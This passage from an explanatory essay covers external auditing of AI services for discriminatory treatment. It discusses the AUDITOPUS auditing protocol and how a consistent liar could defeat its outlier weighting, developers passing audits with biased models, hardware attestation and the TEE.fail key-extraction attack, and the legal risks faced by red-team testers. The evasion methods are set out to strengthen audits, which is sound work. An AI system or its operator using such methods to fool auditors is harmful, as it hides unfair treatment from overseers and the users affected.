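Biswas and colleagues use the total because it equals what a single auditor with all the records would have measured. But neither hospital found a difference between the groups. The 32-point gap arises because most of group B's patients are at the hospital with more positive decisions. NANO would have removed this confounder by stratification. AUDITOPUS therefore measures whether outcomes differ between groups, not whether a model treats comparable people differently.

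A dishonest participant can invent its counts. Biswas and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a single liar can push the estimate into the range treated as fair (within five points of zero in their experiments). This is easier when the true gap is smaller.

To limit the damage, AUDITOPUS runs in rounds. In each round, every honest participant compares the others' new counts with their earlier ones. If a participant's new counts are S standard deviations from what its own history predicts, they get a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so counts that are two standard deviations off get a weight of 1/9. S cannot exceed 8, so even the most suspicious counts keep a weight of 1/81. The system compares each participant only with its own history, because comparing participants with one another would make an honest hospital with unusual patients look dishonest.

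The researchers tested this with 20 honest participants, between 1 and 19 liars, and a Llama model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. Without any defence, the unfair model passed as fair in 97% of audits. Two standard ways of limiting the influence of outliers reduced this to 41% and 24%, and AUDITOPUS reduced it to 3%. In the hardest case, where the gap was only six points, the model still passed in 20% of audits with 19 liars.

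These results are impressive, but the theorem covers only the attack, so there is no proof that the defence works. The researchers assumed that the company treats the participants' questions like any others and that the liars do not coordinate. More importantly, the liars in the experiments kept adjusting their figures to cancel out the honest ones, which is the behaviour the defence detects.

A liar who repeated the same false figures would probably do much better. Honest counts vary by chance, so the published formula gives them an average weight of about 0.22, while perfectly consistent counts get a weight close to 1. Suppose 20 honest participants find positive rates of 10% and 30%, and one liar always reports 100% and 0% from the same number of questions. Those weights would shrink the estimated gap from 20 points to almost nothing. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers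 can evade defences of this type, but argue that such an attacker gives up the ability to adapt. The attacker may not need to adapt, because a company that already knows its model's gap can tell the liar what to report.

### Hardware, logs and insiders

Some questions can only be settled from inside the company. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer who wants to pass an audit with a biased model. The paper concludes that an auditor who can only send queries won't discover hand-edited weights, but one with the training code and data will. If the developer instead trained many models and picked the one that suited it, repeating the training would reveal nothing wrong, so the auditor would also need a plan that the developer had registered in advance.

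Attested hardware can prove which software a company is running. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When a server starts, the chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software or the weights. A user sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The signature shows that the reply is fresh and comes from a genuine chip, and the user can compare the hash with a published one. This works even for closed models, because a company can publish a hash without revealing the weights. Apple uses a similar system for some of its AI features, and its phones send data only to servers whose software is on a public list.

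If every customer sees the same hash, they are all using the same software, but that software may still contain a rule that treats some of them worse. Attestation therefore has to cover the router, the hidden instructions and the safety filters as well as the model, and someone independent has to read the code. Users also have to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from such systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. It requires physical access to the server, which an AI company has.

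Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this reliance on hardware. They let a company prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model, but they can require a lot of extra computing.

Checking logs takes less work than inferring differential treatment from a system's answers. A company could record which model, instructions and safeguards handled each request and give the customer a signed copy. An auditor could then count how often each kind of customer got a weaker model. However, the company could falsify the logs unless attested software produced them.

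Insiders can reveal intent and other things that no test could. In the documents about the Ad Library, which came from several departments at Meta, staff discussed the "prevalence perception" of scam adverts, which suggests they cared about how common the scams appeared. But leaks are rare, and nobody can plan an audit around them.

### AT&T's "unlimited" data

A regulator can demand internal records instead of waiting for a leak. In October 2014, the Federal Trade Commission sued AT&T over mobile plans that the company had sold as unlimited. Since 2011, AT&T had been slowing data speeds for customers on these plans once they passed a monthly threshold, in some cases as low as two gigabytes. The FTC said that speeds typically fell by 80% to 90%, and that AT&T had slowed at least 3.5 million customers a total of more than 25 million times.

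Wehe would probably have missed this, because AT&T's rule depended on a customer's total use. Once a customer passed the limit, the original and inverted replays would have been equally slow. A customer who measured their speed all month could have noticed the drop, but not learned how many others it affected. AT&T's documents also showed that it had received thousands of complaints and that people in its focus groups had objected that "unlimited should mean unlimited".

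AT&T argued that the FTC had no authority over it because it was a telephone company. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2018. In 2019, eight years after the slowing began, AT&T agreed to pay $60 million and to disclose any such limits prominently in its advertising.

### Rules against testing

Outside testers also risk breaking the operator's rules. Many websites ban fake accounts and automated data collection, which twin-account studies usually need. OpenAI's terms forbid users from bypassing its rate limits or safety measures, and a tester who sends thousands of requests about a dangerous topic can easily look like an attacker.

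American researchers used to fear prosecution because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. Alan Mislove and other researchers challenged the law, and in 2020 a federal judge in Washington held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that the Act did not make violating a website's terms of service a crime in itself. The Supreme Court interpreted the law narrowly in another case the following year. But companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political adverts with data from volunteers.

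In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. An independent body, such as a university, would help decide who qualifies for the protection against suspension.

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest online platforms and search engines. It entitles researchers to these services' public data and, since October 2025, has let approved researchers request internal data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access, including through terms that banned them from collecting public data themselves. The Act does not give researchers the same rights over AI services in general.

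Registering researchers with the company protects their accounts but also identifies them as testers, which is the information the company would need to evade their tests. An independent body could avoid this by keeping the list of accounts secret and confirming that an account belongs to a researcher only after the company has suspended it.
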